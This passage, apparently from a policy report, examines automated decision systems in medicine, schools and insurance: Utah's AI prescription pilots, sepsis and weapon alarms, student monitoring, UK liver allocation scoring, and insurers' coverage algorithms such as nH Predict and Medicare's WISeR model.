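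The stakes are mostly lower when software writes a first prescription than when it renews an old one, even though it also makes the diagnosis. The wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin, and the patient can stop using it, whereas a wrong renewal of apixaban could lead to a fatal bleed. Nolla's software also directly examines the condition it treats, which makes it a little more like a defibrillator. It can't detect pregnancy, however, so that safeguard depends on the patient's answer.

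Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. This is the company's own figure, and it too measures agreement. The pilot has just begun and is due to end on October 5, 2027.

Utah has also authorised Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs. The company's software must hand the patient over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Two more pilots, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic-floor therapy, have not yet begun, and the state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

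### Doctors' objections and the lapsed prescription

On April 20, 2026, Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. It also objected that the state had not consulted it first.

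The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board's argument applies even more strongly to the later stages. The pilot continued, and the state set up a working group with the board. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned some of the drugs on the list, and the removal of flecainide suggests earlier consultation would have been useful.

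John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. One fear is that people with addictions could trick the software into supplying drugs, though the ban on controlled substances largely addresses this. Another is that the software could miss subtle signs of trouble. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal, which a clinician would assess as a possible side effect.

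Oskowitz replies that the AI makes more checks than a physician does in a typical visit. It may well ask about rashes more reliably than a busy clinic does, but it still has to interpret the answer. The policy office concedes in its memorandum that a text exchange can't reproduce a clinician's observation of the patient.

Doctronic's strongest argument is that many patients would otherwise go without their medication. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. The policy office cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, but that share includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals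 would do little for them.

Renewal by software should be compared with what each patient would otherwise have had, which is a lapsed prescription for some and a same-afternoon renewal by their clinic for others. If one user in ten would otherwise have run out, all ten take on any extra risk from the software while only one avoids a lapse. The benefit to that person would have to be more than ten times the extra risk to each user for the software to do more good than harm. The published results don't show what share of Doctronic's users would have run out.

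The service may also not reach many of the people it is meant to help. One commentator told Drug Topics (2026) that many patients will probably learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, which may then contact their usual doctor anyway. Patients without internet access can't use the service.

Pharmacists in Utah can already prevent some lapses by dispensing an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The refill can be a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, and the drug cannot be a controlled substance. The policy office cites this rule as a precedent for renewing prescriptions on limited information, but the rule can also get some patients through a three-week wait without missed doses. Doctronic's first stage, in which a physician approves each renewal, can shorten the wait too. To justify removing that physician, the company would have to show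 that waiting for approval makes patients miss doses, or that there are too few physicians to review every request.

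## Alarms for patients and students at risk

Alarm systems in hospitals and schools automate only the monitoring, unlike Utah's prescribing pilots, which aim to let software act without a clinician's approval. The software monitors thousands of patients or students at once and alerts a person when one of them seems to be in danger. That person then decides what to do. (Defibrillators and insulin pumps also monitor people, but they act on their own readings.) An alarm helps only if someone responds to it, so its value depends as much on the response as on the software's risk score.

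### From data to response

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril is in hospital with pneumonia. She could develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve her chances. Every 15 minutes, software calculates a risk score from the latest vital signs and test results in her record. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert appears. A nurse or doctor then has to notice it, examine her and decide whether to treat her.

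Alarm systems in schools work in a similar way. The software scans students' writing or security camera images and alerts a counsellor, a principal or a security office.

Even a correct alarm can be useless. If the woman's doctor ordered antibiotics an hour before the alert, it tells the doctor nothing new.

### Positive predictive value and base rates

Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the software and on how common true cases are, which is the base rate. Suppose one person in 1,000 is in danger, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 people, it detects 90 of the 100 true cases. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 people, or 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, or 1.8%. The general formula is:

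$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

The same software does much better where true cases are more common:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 people | False alarms per 100,000 people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
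| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

When cases are rare, detecting more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share from 1.8% to only 2.0%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 47%.

### Epic's two sepsis models

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first sepsis model from the records company Epic before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model missed 67% of those cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each true one. Only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors would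 have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Epic had reported that its model separated patients with and without sepsis much better than this. The usual measure is the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined the outside studies and got 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap partly to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis, which the researchers considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

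Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. In the cases the new model detected, its score typically reached the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or related tests, depending on the health system.

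This is a clear improvement, but the 60% figure excludes some of the sickest arrivals. The developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so detecting 60% of the remaining cases amounts to only about 42% of the total.

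The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged across hospitals from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than expected, or get far more false alarms.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who have answered many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it, which is called alarm fatigue. This is partly reasonable, because a nurse who has found nothing wrong after 20 alerts has learned that the 21st is probably false too. The danger is that the nurse can't tell which alert is real.

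The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly, so counting flagged patients understates the number of alerts. Staff at the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap when they ran Epic's second model silently at three Massachusetts hospitals. They found six false alarms for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions.

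In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, because muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting also cut the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Many patients who developed sepsis had triggered a false alarm earlier, so their alerts were muted when they became ill. The Massachusetts hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which would probably improve these figures. Even so, a hospital that mutes alerts should check how many sepsis cases begin while they are muted.

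Better software might reduce the need for muting. Cleveland Clinic (2025) tested a Bayesian Health product on more than 3,330 patients at one hospital. It reported ten times fewer false alerts than with older rule-based tools and 46% more identified cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025). These figures come from the health system itself and are relative, so they don't show how many false alarms there were per true case. If the old tools produced 50 false alarms for each true one, a tenfold reduction with 46% more true alarms would still leave more than three false alarms for each true one.

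### Whether hospital alarms prevent deaths

Most studies of sepsis alarms measure only how accurate the alarms are. Only three of the 11 studies covered by *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, measured what happened to patients in practice.

Showing clinicians a risk score may not be enough to improve patients' outcomes. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested screens that showed how patients' risks were changing, along with training for staff. Patients in beds with the displays did no better than those in beds without them. But the trial had a serious flaw, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays and tended to move sicker patients towards them, which made the groups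 harder to compare.

Eleven RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey set their software to alert the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside, when a patient reached the highest risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the team went to 37.5% of high-risk patients after the change, up from 25.3%, and that the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

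The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so some of the raw fall is probably because the later patients were less severely ill. The hospitals had also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the whole programme rather than the algorithm alone.

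A hospital can't judge such a programme just by counting calls to the response team, because a rise in calls can be good or bad. In New Jersey, more calls were the intended result, but *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) counted a call as a bad outcome, along with transfer to intensive care and cardiac arrest. The combined rate of these outcomes was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alarm used in that study.

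Two large randomised trials of alerts based on quite different scores have found fewer deaths. One introduced a sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. According to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, the alert used a simple bedside score with no machine learning and ran silently on each ward until that ward's turn came. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that, among 60,055 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were lower with the alert switched on. The Covid-19 pandemic changed hospital care during the trial, which ran from late 2019 to mid-2021, so the size of the benefit is less certain.

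The other trial tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes it as a way to make nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. Its score depends on a nurse having already noticed something, so it might help less in a hospital with too few nurses to make extra checks.

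Smaller trials also suggest that an alert's effect depends on who receives it. In one emergency department, an alert sent to a pharmacist as well as shown in the record cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

Some widely quoted figures are weaker evidence for the alarms than they seem. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared Bayesian's sepsis software on April 30, 2026. The company has said that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. According to Healthcare Dive, the underlying study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Both groups had the software, so the study can't show how many patients would have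 died without it. Clinicians may also have confirmed alerts faster for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, which could explain some of the difference in deaths.

A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48% of flagged patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of that group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. But a patient whose heart stopped soon after the alert, before anyone came, could have been counted in the second group for that reason alone. A randomised trial of the approach at four Korean hospitals finished recruiting in March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit results in 2027, according to the protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.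 The hospitals did not have to change how staff work, so the trial should show whether a score helps when staff have no set response to it.

### Monitoring students' writing for self-harm

Roughly 1,500 US school districts use software from Gaggle Safety Management, according to Bryan and Lurye's *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (2025). The software scans emails, documents and images in students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, drug use or violence. *Beyond the Classroom*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, notes that the scanning continues outside school hours.

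The companies that sell such software keep their false alarm rates private, so the Associated Press used a public records request to examine one district. Fortune (2025) reported that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, a school called photography students to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected possible nudity.

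A positive predictive value of about a third is better than that of most sepsis alarms. But the alerts covered many kinds of problem, so the figure does not mean that one alert in three identified a suicidal student. It also does not measure how many students in danger the software missed. Some students never write about their distress, and others write about it in private accounts.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. A counsellor there told The Lewiston Tribune (2025) that even less serious alerts gave her a chance to meet students she might not have known. Such conversations are beneficial and do little harm, but Colorado Politics' *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025) describes police arresting students after false alarms.

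No independent research shows that the software lowers student suicide, and a single district is too small to test this. If one student in 10,000 died by suicide each year, a district of 22,000 students would have about two deaths a year, too few to distinguish a real change from chance. Researchers could instead introduce the software in many districts in random order and compare emergency visits for self-harm, which are more common than suicides.

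The monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because the districts end up holding students' most private writing. According to The Independent, Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password.

### A weapon alert in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, which searches the school's camera images for guns, raised an alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

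| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | No one | The software sent out the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's safety director, a safety manager and a police department liaison | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 p.m. | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
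| 7:23 p.m. | Officers from the precinct | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student told WMAR that the officers pointed guns at him and told him to get on the ground (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). They then handcuffed him.

The trained reviewers decided within two minutes that there was no weapon, and the alert was cancelled. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The officers therefore responded to a report of an armed person after the reviewers had ruled out a weapon.

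Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department, but none stopped the response. The school system says it sends alerts to principals only for awareness. Notifying principals only after a reviewer has validated an alert would prevent this failure, though it would delay a warning about a real gun by a minute or two. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training took place, because the district provided no attendance logs.

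Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. With so few real threats, the system would be unusable without the review.

The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and not a person's race. That is weak evidence, because software can make more mistakes with some racial groups without using race as an input. To test for bias, investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups.

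### Flags that can damage a student's prospects

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses information such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to predict, years in advance, whether each student in the middle grades will finish high school on time. Schools can then offer help to those at risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied almost ten years of data and found that the system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could target help just as well by choosing schools and districts with high dropout rates, because a student's surroundings explain so much of the risk.

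The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong, with more errors for Black and Hispanic students. The system could still rank students accurately by risk, because most Wisconsin students graduate on time and even a high-risk group can contain more future graduates than dropouts. A wrong prediction does little harm if it leads to extra tutoring, but it could do lasting harm if teachers expect less of the student or steer her away from harder courses.

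A flag from an AI-writing detector can lead directly to a student being punished. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary.

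Some newer detectors are far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, while the open-source detector did much worse. Their test covered several genres but did not focus on second-language students, so a school with many such students would still have to check its detector on their work.

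Even with a low false positive rate, a student's risk of being falsely accused grows with each essay checked. If the rate is 1% and the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a student with an unusually predictable style could face several accusations while most students face none.

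### Missed cases and false alarms

Responding to an alarm does more good than harm on average if the benefit in true cases, multiplied by their share of alarms, exceeds the harm in false cases, multiplied by theirs. When 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, the benefit of helping one of them has to exceed the harm of responding to about seven false alarms. It almost certainly does if the response is a five-minute check by a nurse. This would be less clear if the hospital gave every flagged patient antibiotics immediately, because the drugs have side effects and contribute to antibiotic resistance.

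| Alarm | Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm | A safer first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Death or organ damage | Staff time, needless treatment, alarm fatigue | A nurse examines the patient |
| Self-harm | Suicide or serious injury | Lost privacy and trust, sometimes a police visit | A counsellor talks to the student |
| Weapon | Deaths in a shooting | A frightened student, or one whom police shoot by mistake | Trained staff check the image |
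| Dropout | A student leaves school without help | Wasted support or lower expectations | The school offers tutoring |
| AI-written work | An undeserved mark | Punishment of an honest student | The teacher asks about the drafts |

In the first three rows, missed cases are usually worse than false alarms, so a low threshold is justified as long as the first response is mild. For AI-written work, a wrongful punishment is usually worse than a missed case, and a student can't prove her innocence by running the detector again. A high threshold therefore makes sense, and no one should ever be punished on a detector's result alone.

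A mild first response still requires someone to be available. Gaggle can raise an alert at two in the morning, when no counsellor is at work, and a district must then pay someone to be on call, wait until school opens or send the police. The Kenwood alert also came after school hours, so the school's officer passed it to the precinct.

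## Ranking patients for organs and deciding insurance cover

Surgeons can usually give a donated liver to only one patient, so someone has to decide who comes first. In the UK, a formula ranks most adults waiting for a liver. US insurers also have to decide which care to pay for, and some use software to predict how much care a patient needs or to check requests against their rules.

### How a score is built

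The designers of a ranking score first choose the outcome they want more of, such as years of life, and then a time horizon, which is how far into the future they count it. Next they choose predictors, such as age and blood tests, and use past patients' records to estimate how each one relates to the outcome. A program can then score every patient and rank them.

Calculating the ranking is arithmetic, but the steps before it involve moral choices. Designers could rank liver patients by need (who would die soonest without a transplant), by utility (who would live longest with one) or by benefit (who would gain the most time). Ranking by need would put a man with a week to live first, even if a transplant would give him only three more months. *Benefit in liver transplantation* points out that the most urgent patients are extremely ill by the time they get an organ, which often shortens their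 survival afterwards.

The UK chose to rank patients by benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a simulation compared the three approaches with the existing system, and ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. The second result is unsurprising because a benefit score is designed to gain years, and the simulation could not show that years of life are the right thing to maximise.

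Choosing predictors also involves ethical judgement. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes how predicting patients' behaviour could increase the total benefit from scarce organs. But a patient could then be denied a liver because of what other people like her had done, much as some students in England received lower grades in 2020 because of their schools' past results.

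### The UK's liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives its aims as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score is a patient's predicted survival with a transplant minus the predicted survival without one, over five years:

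$$\text{Score} = \int_0^5 \left[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\right]dt$$

*S*(*t*) is the chance that the patient is alive after *t* years, so each half of the calculation gives the average number of years lived out of the next five. A woman expected to live for 2 of those years without a transplant and 4.5 with one would score 2.5.

The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the order can change with each liver. Some patients come ahead of the ranking. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* lists several groups that the scheme ranks by waiting time instead, including people who will die soon without a transplant. The score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have stopped working. If the donor died because the heart stopped, transplant centres choose the patient.

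A surgeon can decline a liver that the scheme offers, so the score assists a human decision about the patient at the top of the list. For a patient far down the list, the score works more like an autonomous system, because no one individually reviews the decision to pass her over.

### A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old

Suppose two patients, aged 25 and 60, could both receive the same liver. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has a constant death rate. The younger patient's is 0.2 a year without a transplant and 0.025 with one. The older patient's is 0.5 without and 0.07 with. At a rate of *h*, the average number of years lived within a horizon of *T* years is (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*, which gives these results:

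| Horizon | Age 25: with | Without | Gain | Age 60: with | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 years | 15.7 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Lifetime | 40.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

The 60-year-old ranks first if the ranking counts gains over five years, mainly because he would probably die soon without the liver. Over a lifetime, the 25-year-old gains almost three times as much as he does. The order changes at a time horizon between 13 and 14 years.

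More accurate predictions would not settle which horizon is right, because the table assumes that the program predicts both patients' death rates exactly. One argument for a five-year horizon is that it gives the near future of old and young people equal weight. One argument for a lifetime horizon is that the older patient has already had 35 more years, and that all the years a transplant adds should count. But a lifetime horizon could leave many older patients permanently behind younger ones, and some would die waiting.

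The five-year limit fits poorly with the scheme's aim of gaining life-years, since it ignores 33.5 of the 35 years the younger patient would gain. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups explain that the scheme began with this limit because longer-term data were lacking.

US states faced a similar choice in 2020, when they planned how to ration ventilators if Covid-19 patients outnumbered the machines. Many plans used the SOFA score, which gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. The score therefore mostly reflects the short-term risk of death. Some plans also counted illnesses that shorten life over several years, which could give disabled patients lower priority. Pennsylvania revised its plan that April after a federal civil-rights complaint.

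### Younger patients on the UK's list

In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues called for more transparency about how the score worked in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The evidence on age came mainly from a later study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), who modelled scores using the ages and blood results of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit over about 21 years. They found that the formula predicted more benefit as patients got older. According to the passage that PSC Support quotes, some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list would have scored higher than many younger patients with severe disease.

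The five-year limit probably explains part of this. The prediction of survival without a transplant may explain another part, because a patient predicted to die sooner without one has more to gain. Researchers can check that prediction against what happened to real patients, but data can't determine how many future years should count.

Staff at NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme by citing its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. They said the organisation was monitoring the scheme and investigating signs that it disadvantaged some patients. Attia, Webb and colleagues also noted that death rates had evened out across the age range, which is a gain for older patients.

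These results only partly address the complaint. A young patient who waits three years and survives counts as a success in the figures for deaths on the list, however ill she was while waiting. One patient who had a transplant at 39 told the charities that by the second year of waiting, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The charities want the scheme to consider quality of life, although they accept that it is hard to compare between diseases.

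NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the formula several times, and some changes show how much a technical detail can matter. Statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to update the estimates, so they examined which year's patients the model used as its baseline. The agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records the decision to switch the baseline from the earliest year in the data to the 2013–2016 group. The agency updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the weight for being an inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. It also adjusted the score to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer.

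A wider review of the scheme is now complete, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the next phase, putting it into effect. Rowe co-authored both critiques by Attia's team. PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review* agrees that the scheme needs to change and backs recommendations to help people with PSC, a liver disease often diagnosed in patients in their twenties or thirties.

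### When spending stands in for medical need

People can reasonably disagree about how far ahead a liver score should predict, but some other scores predict an outcome that few people would defend once they understood it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the standard example, a commercial program of a kind that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

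Sick people usually cost more to treat, so cost seemed a convenient measure of need. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

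The program did not use race as a predictor, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It would therefore have passed an audit that checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions. Making it more accurate would only have improved its predictions of cost, which was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

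### Predicted length of stay and the nH Predict lawsuit

Insurers can make a similar mistake when they predict how long someone will need care. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, an older patient may need several weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the plan decides how much of it to cover.

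Suppose software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days of care, and half of the patients like her need more. If the insurer stopped paying for all of them on day 17, half would lose cover too early, even though the prediction was right. Past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, so length of stay can be as misleading a measure of need as spending was.

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has a tool called nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth developed. The families of two dead members sued in 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the central allegation is that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny cover in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs also claim that the tool overrode physicians' judgement.

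UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this. A spokesperson says in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool helps caregivers plan and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. The news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. No court has ruled on whether that report is accurate, but if it is, the prediction could have largely determined how long patients stayed, even if an employee made every decision.

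The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. In February 2025 the court allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and dismissed the others. It later refused to limit the first round of evidence-gathering. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

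In May the court set new deadlines for the plaintiffs to seek approval to sue on behalf of all affected members. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on officially filed insurance rates, as the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. The court has not ruled on whether the use of nH Predict wrongly deprived anyone of care.

### Why the share of appeals won is not the error rate

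Critics of automated denials often cite the share that patients overturn on appeal. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites federal inspectors' findings that 75% of denied requests in Medicare Advantage were overturned on appeal, as were 95% of denied requests for care after a hospital stay. The 75% covers only denials that someone appealed, which were about 1% of the total in the inspectors' 2018 report, although the letter's wording could suggest that three-quarters of all denials were wrong.

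Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials and 75 appeals succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right result, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 75 to 9,975, because nobody has checked the other 9,900. Patients and doctors probably appeal the strongest cases, as Texas school districts did when they chose essays for rescoring. But many patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. A successful appeal may also include records that the first reviewer never saw.

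A better method is to have physicians review a random sample of all denials. The same inspectors did this for a 2022 report and found that 13% of the sampled prior authorisation denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 10,000 denials would include 1,300 wrong ones, far more than the 75 that appeals would reveal in the example and far fewer than 7,500. The sample dated from 2019 and covered denials in general, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of today's software.

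### Medicare's WISeR model

Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, had rarely required it.

In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies assess requests for coverage, and CMS encouraged them to use AI. A clinician must review every denial.

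The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. Suppose a company's share is 20% and an injection costs $1,000. The company earns $200 for refusing a request and nothing for approving it. If it wrongly refuses 100 injections and patients win ten appeals, it earns $18,000 from the other 90. Poor quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS, so the company would keep at least $16,200. However, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* also allows the agency to withhold payment altogether or remove a company for poor performance.

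*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to at least four of the six companies about delays and other failures in the first three months after launch. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Ohio company's software was so far from ready that the company planned to approve every request automatically until it could finish the work. EFF's records also show that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them denied more than it approved, but these totals do not show how many of the denials were wrong.

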